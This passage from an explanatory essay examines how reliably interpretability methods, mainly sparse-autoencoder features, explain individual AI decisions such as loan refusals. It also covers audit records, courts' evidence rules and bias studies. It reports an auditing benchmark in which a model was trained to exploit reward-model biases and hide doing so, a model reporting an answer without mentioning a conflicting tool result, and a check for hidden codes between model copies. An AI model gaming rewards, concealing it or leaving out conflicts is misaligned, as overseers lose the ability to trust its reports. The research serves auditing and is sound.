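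The 73.2% figure gives every combination of options equal weight, whereas real analysts would probably cluster around a few familiar settings, so it is not the probability that two real auditors would disagree. It also comes from one small model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a repeat on Pythia-160M. On the other hand, the software lacks at least one defensible replacement method, so the range of choices is wider than the one tested.

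### Why circuits vary

Some of the variation comes from the data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in three models on 100 resampled versions of the same dataset. The overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged 0.56. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this figure is above 0.8.

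Changing the settings while keeping the data fixed could make the explanations differ more. In a small Llama model, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections that reproduced the model's answers about equally well. Their overlap was 0.086, which works out to three shared connections.

Even when calculated exactly, a connection's effect in GPT-2 small varied from prompt to prompt. Its standard deviation was often about half its average, and with the usual gradient approximation it was often larger than the average. This is a bigger problem for a general account of a model than for an explanation of one refusal, because an average over many prompts depends on which prompts the analyst sampled, while an auditor of a refusal has a single application. For a fixed input and replacement value, removing a component has one exact effect, so every auditor who measures it should get the same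 number. Auditors can still disagree about which replacement value to use and which effects to include in the letter.

Two auditors who agree on the criteria may still reach different explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and 85 of them reproduced its answers perfectly. On average, each of these could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. When they repeated this with many networks of different sizes, none had exactly one interpretation. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer interpretations, so the problem may be milder in models that do many things, but nobody can list all the circuits in a large model to find out.

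More data can reduce the instability in the first study, but it can't remove this kind of non-uniqueness. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether that matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, and someone who only wants to predict or control a model could likewise accept more than one explanation. An applicant has more reason to object, since the lender could pick whichever of two equally good explanations is harder to challenge.

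### What carries over to features

Explaining a refusal with SAE features involves several of the choices in Mahale's study, including the replacement value, the output score and the threshold. Auditors also choose the dictionary's size, type, layer and training text, and the feature labels, but they don't choose the prompts, because the application is fixed. The study's percentages for circuits therefore can't be applied to features, but its method can.

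Suppose a lender declares three dictionary sizes, two types of SAE and five seeds, and so must train 30 SAEs. Two attribution baselines, two attribution formulas and three reporting thresholds give 12 letters per SAE, 360 in total. If 330 of them (92%) give "missed payment" as a reason, that reason passes at a tolerance of 10%. If 150 of them (42%) mention the postcode, neither "the postcode counted" nor "the postcode didn't count" passes, even at 20%. To find out whether it counted, the lender would have to change the address and run the model again.

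Passing shows only that the analyses agree, since dictionaries that share a flaw can agree on the wrong reason.

### A record for the second auditor

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues point to biology, where a reporting standard sets out the minimum information others need to interpret and repeat experiments on gene activity. A similar minimum for one refusal might look like this:

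| Record | Why the second auditor needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Model version and a digital fingerprint of its weights | The lender may have updated the model without renaming it |
| Exact input, including the lender's instructions and the order of the fields | A change of wording can switch features on or off |
| Sampling settings and seed, if the model writes text | The same application might get a different decision on another run |
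| SAE weights, layer and training settings | Feature numbers and strengths mean nothing without the dictionary, and the settings are needed to train a comparable one |
| Labels, who or what wrote them, and from which passages | Someone may have reworded a label after seeing the decision |
| Output score, attribution formula and baseline | Against the average applicant, "postcode area" contributes 0.4 instead of 1.2 |
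| Reporting threshold and any grouping of features | These determine which contributions become reasons |
| Hardware, software versions, numerical precision and batch size | Rounding can change the result slightly |

Afroze warns in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* that the version of a system that researchers validated may differ from the one that produced the evidence in a case. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log their operation automatically. Those logs would cover the credit system, but the lender would probably have to log the SAE and attribution settings itself.

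The last row of the table matters because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order when the batch size or the hardware changes. The differences are tiny, but they can move a feature across the cutoff of a TopK SAE, or move a contribution from 1.0001 to 0.9999 and remove a reason from the letter. The record should therefore also include the contributions just below the threshold.

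The lender could also save the activations when the model makes the decision. For an application of 2,000 tokens and a layer with 4,096 numbers per token, the saved activations take up about 16 megabytes at the usual precision. The second auditor would still need to run the model to check that they came from this application.

#### Repeating and confirming

An auditor who repeats the calculation from a complete record should get the same letter, apart from rounding. Repeating it can expose an arithmetic mistake, a substituted model or an edited label, but not an unusual dictionary, because both auditors use the same one. A successful repeat also doesn't show that different analyses would agree. In Mahale's study, a script recomputes the main results from the raw data and passes all 36 checks, yet the analyses still disagree on 73.2% of pairs.

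To confirm the explanation, the second auditor needs to train and label a new dictionary without seeing the first auditor's letter. Many features don't reappear after retraining, so the auditors should compare broad reasons, such as the applicant's address, rather than individual features. They could also check whether both explanations correctly predict the decision when the address changes.

If the auditors compare many letters, they should correct for chance agreement, as kappa does. Suppose each gives "missed payment" as a reason in 90% of letters. They would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of letters even if they assigned the reason at random. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.17, which is poor.

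### A lender that prefers one answer

A lender may want to keep the postcode out of the letter. In the earlier retraining example, "postcode area" reappeared in 40% of new explanations. If the lender trained three dictionaries and the runs were independent, it would have a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) of getting at least one letter that doesn't mention the postcode. It could send that letter with a complete record, and any auditor who repeated the calculation would confirm it.

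Mahale compares this to psychology, where undisclosed choices in analysis once let researchers present almost any result as significant. The record should therefore list every analysis the lender ran, including the ones it didn't use. Lan and colleagues recommend similar practices for interpretability research, such as reporting negative cases and choosing examples at random. For sparse features, they recommend checking how often a feature fails to activate when its concept is present, and whether absorption is the cause.

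Requiring a good score for the explanation isn't enough to prevent this. Mahale cites research showing that two common scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can be inflated without changing the model's predictions or the explanations. Sufficiency measures how well the chosen parts reproduce the output by themselves, and comprehensiveness measures how much the output degrades without them.

A lender could also manipulate the explanation through the input. Researchers have published attacks in which small, deliberate changes to a text alter the active SAE features while the model's output stays much the same. The lender writes the instructions around each applicant's text and decides the order of the fields, so it could look for a template under which "postcode area" stays weak and the model still refuses the same people. An auditor could check for this by explaining the same application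 under several neutral templates. If the postcode appears as a reason under all of those but not under the lender's template, the lender would need to explain the difference.

Mahale's filing rule has a gap here too, because the provider declares which analyses count. Each option needs a citation, but a lender could cite only the options that suit it. A regulator could draw up the list instead. Alternatively, the lender could submit its dictionaries and settings in advance, and the regulator could pick a combination at random for each disputed refusal.

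### What courts ask of expert evidence

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party offering an expert in US federal court to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help decide the case, uses sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. For judging reliability, Afroze lists four factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*: whether others can test the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, and whether experts generally accept it. The Court also mentioned standards that control how the method is carried out.

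Feature explanations are strongest on testability, because an auditor can change the application and check whether the explanation predicted the result. Peer review is less reassuring, since Lan and colleagues describe two contradictory studies that both passed it. Experts disagree about whether features are the model's own variables, and Lan and colleagues say the field has no widely enforced standards for auditing its experiments.

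The error rate is the hardest factor to satisfy. Disagreement between analyses only gives a minimum. If at most one of Mahale's nine statements is right, at least 59% of the analyses gave a wrong one. Agreement wouldn't give the actual rate either, because all the analyses could be wrong. To estimate it, a lender could train test models to refuse loans for known reasons, such as a missed payment, and count how often auditors who haven't been told the reason find it, though the rate might be different for the real model.

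A court might accept an average error rate over all loan applications, even if the explanations were much less reliable for unusual ones. Afroze notes a similar case from 2021, in which a federal appeals court admitted the results of DNA-matching software without requiring separate error rates for different kinds of sample. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), a chapter of the manual for US judges, suggests asking whether an AI model was designed for the use at hand. A lender's opponent could ask the same about SAEs, which researchers developed to study models in general.

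The rules are less clear when no expert testifies, such as when a loan officer reads out the list of reasons that the lender's software printed. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply to AI output presented this way. The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to cover it. Under the latest version, the party offering the evidence would have to meet Rule 702's reliability conditions, give the other side notice and ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence.

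The draft is not in force. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, and in May 2026 it decided to study the rule further instead of sending it on for approval. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years away at the earliest. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The states haven't agreed on a solution either, according to law professor Jeffrey Bellin's abstract in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*.

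These rules apply to an applicant's evidence as well as a lender's. An applicant who wants to use features to prove that the postcode affected the decision needs an expert with a reliable method and access to the model. Courts have disagreed about whether to grant that kind of access. Afroze reports that courts in California and Pennsylvania refused to make developers of DNA software hand over their source code, while a New Jersey appeals court ordered one to do so in 2021, under a protective order. Without a similar order, the applicant's expert could neither repeat the lender's calculation nor train a second dictionary on the model's activations.

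## Do features explain real decisions better than other methods?

An applicant's expert can learn something about a lender's model without seeing its activations by submitting edited test applications, if the lender accepts them. Features are worth the extra work only if they reveal something that easier methods like this one miss. Researchers have tried features, and related directions in activation space, on hiring, medicine, auctions and web browsing.

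### Hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job candidates. They used real résumés from information technology and changed only the names, to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With a plain job prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. The differences always favoured Black and female candidates, even after the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from the company's description.

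The models' stated reasons never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model that reasons before it answers. Its decision flipped on 63 résumés when the name changed, and its reasoning did not refer to race or gender on any of them. An applicant given that reasoning as an explanation would not have learned that the name affected the decision.

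Asking for reasons also changed some decisions. Three commercial models showed a racial gap of 6–9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they had to reason first, but returned when they were also told to select only the top 10%. So if a lender's model decides without writing reasons, and the lender later asks it to decide again and explain why, its reasons may not explain the original decision.

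Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. They did not use an SAE. For race and for gender, they took the difference between the average activations for two groups, scaled it and set its length to 1 to get a direction u. At every layer and token, they replaced the activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the groups average 1 and 3 along the direction, b is 2, and a candidate whose activation measures 2.8 is moved to 2, like everyone else. This brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

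The edit also worked when the résumés had no names and the clue to race was a college, such as Morehouse (which is historically Black) or Emory. Deleting names from applications would not have removed that clue. The researchers had derived the direction from a separate set of artificial texts, so it seems to capture race more generally than any one clue does.

The edit's results are all averages over many résumés. The results for single decisions came from the simplest method, swapping the name and running the model again. Someone could apply the edit to one résumé and see whether the decision changes, but they would first have to decide that race or gender was worth testing.

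### Medicine

A feature for race can reveal associations that nobody specified. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) ran hospital discharge summaries through two Gemma 2 models with public SAEs and looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The most predictive feature in each model was active on "African American" and on conditions more common among Black patients. It was also active on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

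The public labels were unreliable for medical text. One feature labelled as references to vehicle maintenance and repairs was active on mentions of heart valve replacements, and one about highways was active on words such as "bypass". Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model write new labels from clinical notes. A lender that took its labels from a public website could make similar mistakes.

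They then steered the models with the race feature and asked whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering with a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. Race never appeared as a factor in the models' reasoning.

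The size of the effect calls for some caution because the researchers chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced, and their formula feeds the edited reconstruction into the model, which also deletes the reconstruction error. These problems don't easily explain the contrast with the feature for white patients. But a steering result doesn't measure how much race influenced an answer the model gave without steering.

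Removing the race feature helped on a simple task. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and removing the feature reduced it to 46%.

On more realistic tasks, the result was the reverse. The researchers took patient notes and pain treatment scenarios, wrote a Black and a white version of each, and compared the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". They also removed all the race features they could find, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one:

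| Question | Model | Black version minus white version | Change in the yes-minus-no score after removing race features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| Risk of gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| Give pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Risk of uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Give pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

All five racial gaps were statistically significant. Removing the features left three of them unchanged and reduced the fibroids gap by only 0.05, or about a tenth. A sentence in the prompt telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced four of the five gaps, though it overcorrected on cocaine abuse.

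Changing the patient's race and rerunning the model showed that race mattered, but an auditor who had read only the attributions of the race features would have concluded that it hardly did, since none of them had an average effect above about 0.07. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex cases the model may spread race across many features and mix it with clinical concepts. Marks and colleagues removed gender from a classifier in this way, but their task was much simpler. Both the gaps and the feature effects are averages over 100 to 437 cases per task, and the study does not explain any one patient's result.

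#### Tracing an answer to training examples

A doctor might also ask which past cases taught the model to give an answer. Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026), in *Correcting Influence*, propose a method for this with medicine in mind, though their main tests use general knowledge questions. It builds on influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test question would change if one training example counted slightly more:

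influence = −g_test · H⁻¹ g_train

Here g_test and g_train are the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights, for the question and for the training example, and H is a matrix describing the curvature of the training loss. Yu and colleagues divide this influence among the features active in the training example. Each feature's share is its strength times the effect on g_train of increasing that strength by one unit, much as in ordinary attribution.

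Putting the sparse autoencoder (SAE) permanently inside the model makes every answer pass through the features. This removes the unlabelled reconstruction error from the explanation, because the error no longer reaches the output. On one set of questions, it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points in a Qwen model and 2.4 points in a Llama model. A lender could do the same before deploying a model, so that no part of a score could bypass the SAE at that layer.

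For each question, the researchers removed the most influential features and measured the effect. Removing 50 to 100 of them hurt the model's ability to answer correctly far more than removing the most active features did. This tests individual outputs, although the researchers report averages. However, 50 features are too many to list in a letter explaining a decision.

In one example, the question was why the constellation Orion seems to change position. The method retrieved a training question about the Earth's rotation making stars appear to move, and the shared features were active on phrases such as "Earth rotating on its axis". The match makes sense, but nobody retrained the model without that example to see whether the answer changed. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are not a substitute for retraining. A lender that explained a loan refusal by citing an earlier borrower's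 file would also have to protect that borrower's privacy.

### Auctions

Features can look most convincing in small models with numerical outputs. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that takes two bidders' valuations of five items and determines who gets each item and what they pay. The study's SAE had 512 features, with 32 active at a time, and its reconstructions hardly changed the network's allocations or payments. The unexplained part of a decision, a major problem in language models, is therefore almost absent here.

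A language model labelled each feature and linked it to an economic outcome, such as the seller's revenue. A second copy of the model, given the label and the linked outcome, predicted when the feature would be active. The feature was active in 63% of the auctions where the model predicted it would be, compared with about half for guessing. The researchers then multiplied each feature's strength by 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. For 165 of the 512 features, the average outcome moved steadily in the direction the researchers had specified beforehand. Nearly all of these responses were close to a straight line, so the simple attribution formula should work well on them.

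The study also explains two individual auctions, but with weaker evidence. For each one, Kong and colleagues interpret the five most active features. They did not change any feature in those auctions, and a feature can be very active without having much influence. In one auction, almost nothing was sold, and the list included a feature that lowers revenue and one that lowers total welfare, which comes close to restating the result. In the other, revenue was high, yet four of the five features either increase a bidder's gain or reduce the share of value that the bidder pays. Kong and colleagues infer that the seller earned a lot because the items went to the bidders who valued them most. That may be right, but the outputs and valuations already show who won and how much they valued the items.

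The researchers could have better explained the auction with few sales by halving and doubling each listed feature in that auction and recording the effect. They could also have raised one bidder's valuations and run the network again. They already had the tools for the first test, and the second doesn't need an SAE.

### An agent that invents buttons

Probes are the closest alternative to features, because both are computed from the model's activations. Training a probe requires labelled examples of what it should detect, while training an SAE doesn't. In Google DeepMind's tests, probes built from a few features mostly did no better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data.

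In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried both on one kind of mistake. They had Qwen2.5-7B browse live websites, choosing each action from a list of what was possible on the page. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it chose something that wasn't on the list, such as typing in a search box that didn't exist.

A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these mistakes before the model had written anything, scoring 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. Steering along a probe's direction fixed up to 85% of the mistakes but broke 7% of the valid actions. At those rates, steering all 2,071 actions would fix about 570 and break about 100. Adjusting the attention heads and MLP layers that seemed most responsible fixed at most 8.9% of the mistakes.

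A public SAE did not give comparable results. The features that differed most between mistakes and valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. Aghzal and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's training data, which contained ordinary text but no browsing sessions. They cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) as earlier evidence that SAEs do worse when the data change.

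The comparison put the SAE at a disadvantage. The probes were trained on more than a thousand labelled actions from the same task, and the researchers could choose the best of 28 layers for probing. They tried the SAE at only one late layer and judged its features by the words they promote, which is weak evidence of what activates them. An SAE trained on browsing sessions might have done better.

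The probe also explains less than its score suggests, because it can flag an action as probably a mistake but can't provide the reason. Prediction and steering both became much worse when the researchers replaced the list's JSON code with a numbered list, which shows that the probe's direction was partly tied to the prompt's format. Similarly, a lender's probe for "will be refused" might predict refusals well but wouldn't give the applicant a reason.

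Changing the input was difficult here too. When the researchers scrambled the action list, the model often still made a valid choice if it had used the same element earlier, because it could copy the element from its history. When they removed the chosen action from the list, the model invented an action in only 38% of cases, and the rest of the session then took a different course. A loan application is easier to test because it usually leads to one score and the lender can restore the original file after every edit.

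### Models trained to explain themselves

A model's stated reasons fail partly because ordinary training doesn't check them against what the model does. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) added that check in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B", removed the hint, and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. Then they trained a copy of the model to predict the result.

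On new questions, the trained copy got the whole prediction right 83.4% of the time. Without this training, the model scored 8.9%, and its answers rarely indicated that the hint had made a difference. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same results, reached only 58.1%, so a model seems to have some advantage in explaining itself. The pattern was the same when the models predicted the effect of replacing part of an activation with one from another sentence, with scores of 64.0% for Qwen's own copy, 54.1% for Llama and 5.0% without training.

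This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn to give reasons that match its behaviour. It also concerns single outputs, since each prediction is about one question. But the experiments that supplied the right answers are ones a lender could run on the disputed application itself. Asking the trained copy what would happen without the missed payment takes one model run, the same as deleting the missed payment and running the original model. The original model's result is exact, whereas the trained copy was wrong about one time in six. Li and colleagues also say that in high-stakes cases people must check such explanations with more rigorous methods.

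A trained copy would be more useful where reruns are impractical, as in the browsing sessions, but Li and colleagues tested only much shorter tasks. The copy predicts the effect of the change it is asked about, so users still need to ask the right question. The method could also help label features. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained to describe SAE features, its descriptions of new ones scored 76% for similarity to the published labels. Copying the label of the nearest known feature scored 59%.

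### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool Anthropic used on its cybersecurity incidents, describes an activation in a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of features. The user doesn't have to ask it a question.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description. Another, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation ĥ. Training goes as follows:

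1. Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of many text fragments, listing what a model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. Both copies learn from these summaries and the matching activations. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explain 30–40% of the variance.
2. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the ones from which the reconstructor gets closest to h, as measured by ‖h − ĥ‖².
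3. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions to rebuild h more accurately. By the end, the reconstructions explain 60–80% of the variance.

None of these steps rewards a description for being true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, so to check for this the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that the words' ordinary meaning carries most of the information.

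The descriptions do contain made-up details. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet, the NLA correctly indicated that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit", but it also quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Readers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way.

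#### The auditing benchmark

To test whether NLAs help an investigator, the researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted motive, the kind of model that had recommended chocolate for a soup. The model had been taught, through fake research documents, that the system scoring its answers in training had 52 odd biases, then trained to exploit most of them and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the common motive behind the model's odd behaviour.

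In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed features for separate habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the motive that connected them.

This is the most direct comparison between the two methods, and agents did better with the NLA than with the SAE. Two details weaken this result. First, both tools were trained only on general text, but the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained what the fake documents had taught. In earlier work, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included those documents. Second, the study used revised grading rules that gave more credit for evidence from inside the model. Even with an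 NLA, the agents failed at least 85% of the time.

#### Using an NLA on one decision

An NLA description doesn't quantify how much each statement contributed to the output. To test a statement, an analyst can edit it, pass the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and steer the model with the difference between the two activations. In one experiment, Claude was asked for an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, odd answers became more common. This method is less reliable than editing the input. In another experiment, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

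SAE features can supply the missing numbers. In another test, Claude did a sum with a calculator tool that researchers had rigged. The right answer was 491, the tool returned 492, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's output suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph then showed that an "ends in 91" feature, already active on the question, outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The two methods agree in their explanation of this one output.

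The methods also differ in how much computation they need. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so running it on every token of a 2,000-token application would produce about a million tokens of text. An SAE needs only a couple of matrix multiplications per token, so a lender could run one on every application it receives.

### Which method for which application

For an ordinary loan form, few methods explain a decision better than changing the entries. A form with 20 fields allows 20 single changes and 190 changes of two fields at once. A lender can run all 210 in minutes, and they would reveal most single causes and many pairs of fields that can substitute for each other. Investigators found the racial gaps in hiring and medicine this way, although they had to suspect race first. A probe or a group direction works well when the lender already knows what to look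 for and wants to monitor it across thousands of files.

Free text is harder to test by changing the input, because a personal statement of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs of sentences, and deleting sentences can't test a quality that runs through all of them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes answered English messages in Russian. It still answered one such message in Russian after researchers replaced the word "vodka", the apparent cause, with "champagne". NLA descriptions showed that the model had classed the writer as a native Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared. That led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

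A loan model could react to signs that English is not an applicant's first language. No field on the form records this, and an auditor might never think to test for it. If the SAE has a feature for it, that feature can appear at the top of an attribution without anyone looking for it. This is the distinct advantage of features over probes, edited inputs and trained explainers, which all need someone to choose the question. The race feature that responded to cocaine and prison is an example, and so is OpenAI's "provocative" feature. But these are individual successes, and on the auditing benchmark SAEs did not make the agents more likely to succeed.

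The auditor would then have the statement rewritten in fluent English with the same facts, and run the model on both versions. As a control, the auditor would also test a rewrite that changes as many words but keeps the signs of a non-native speaker. If the model approves the loan only with the fluent version, the applicant has grounds for complaint, which the auditor might not have found without the SAE.
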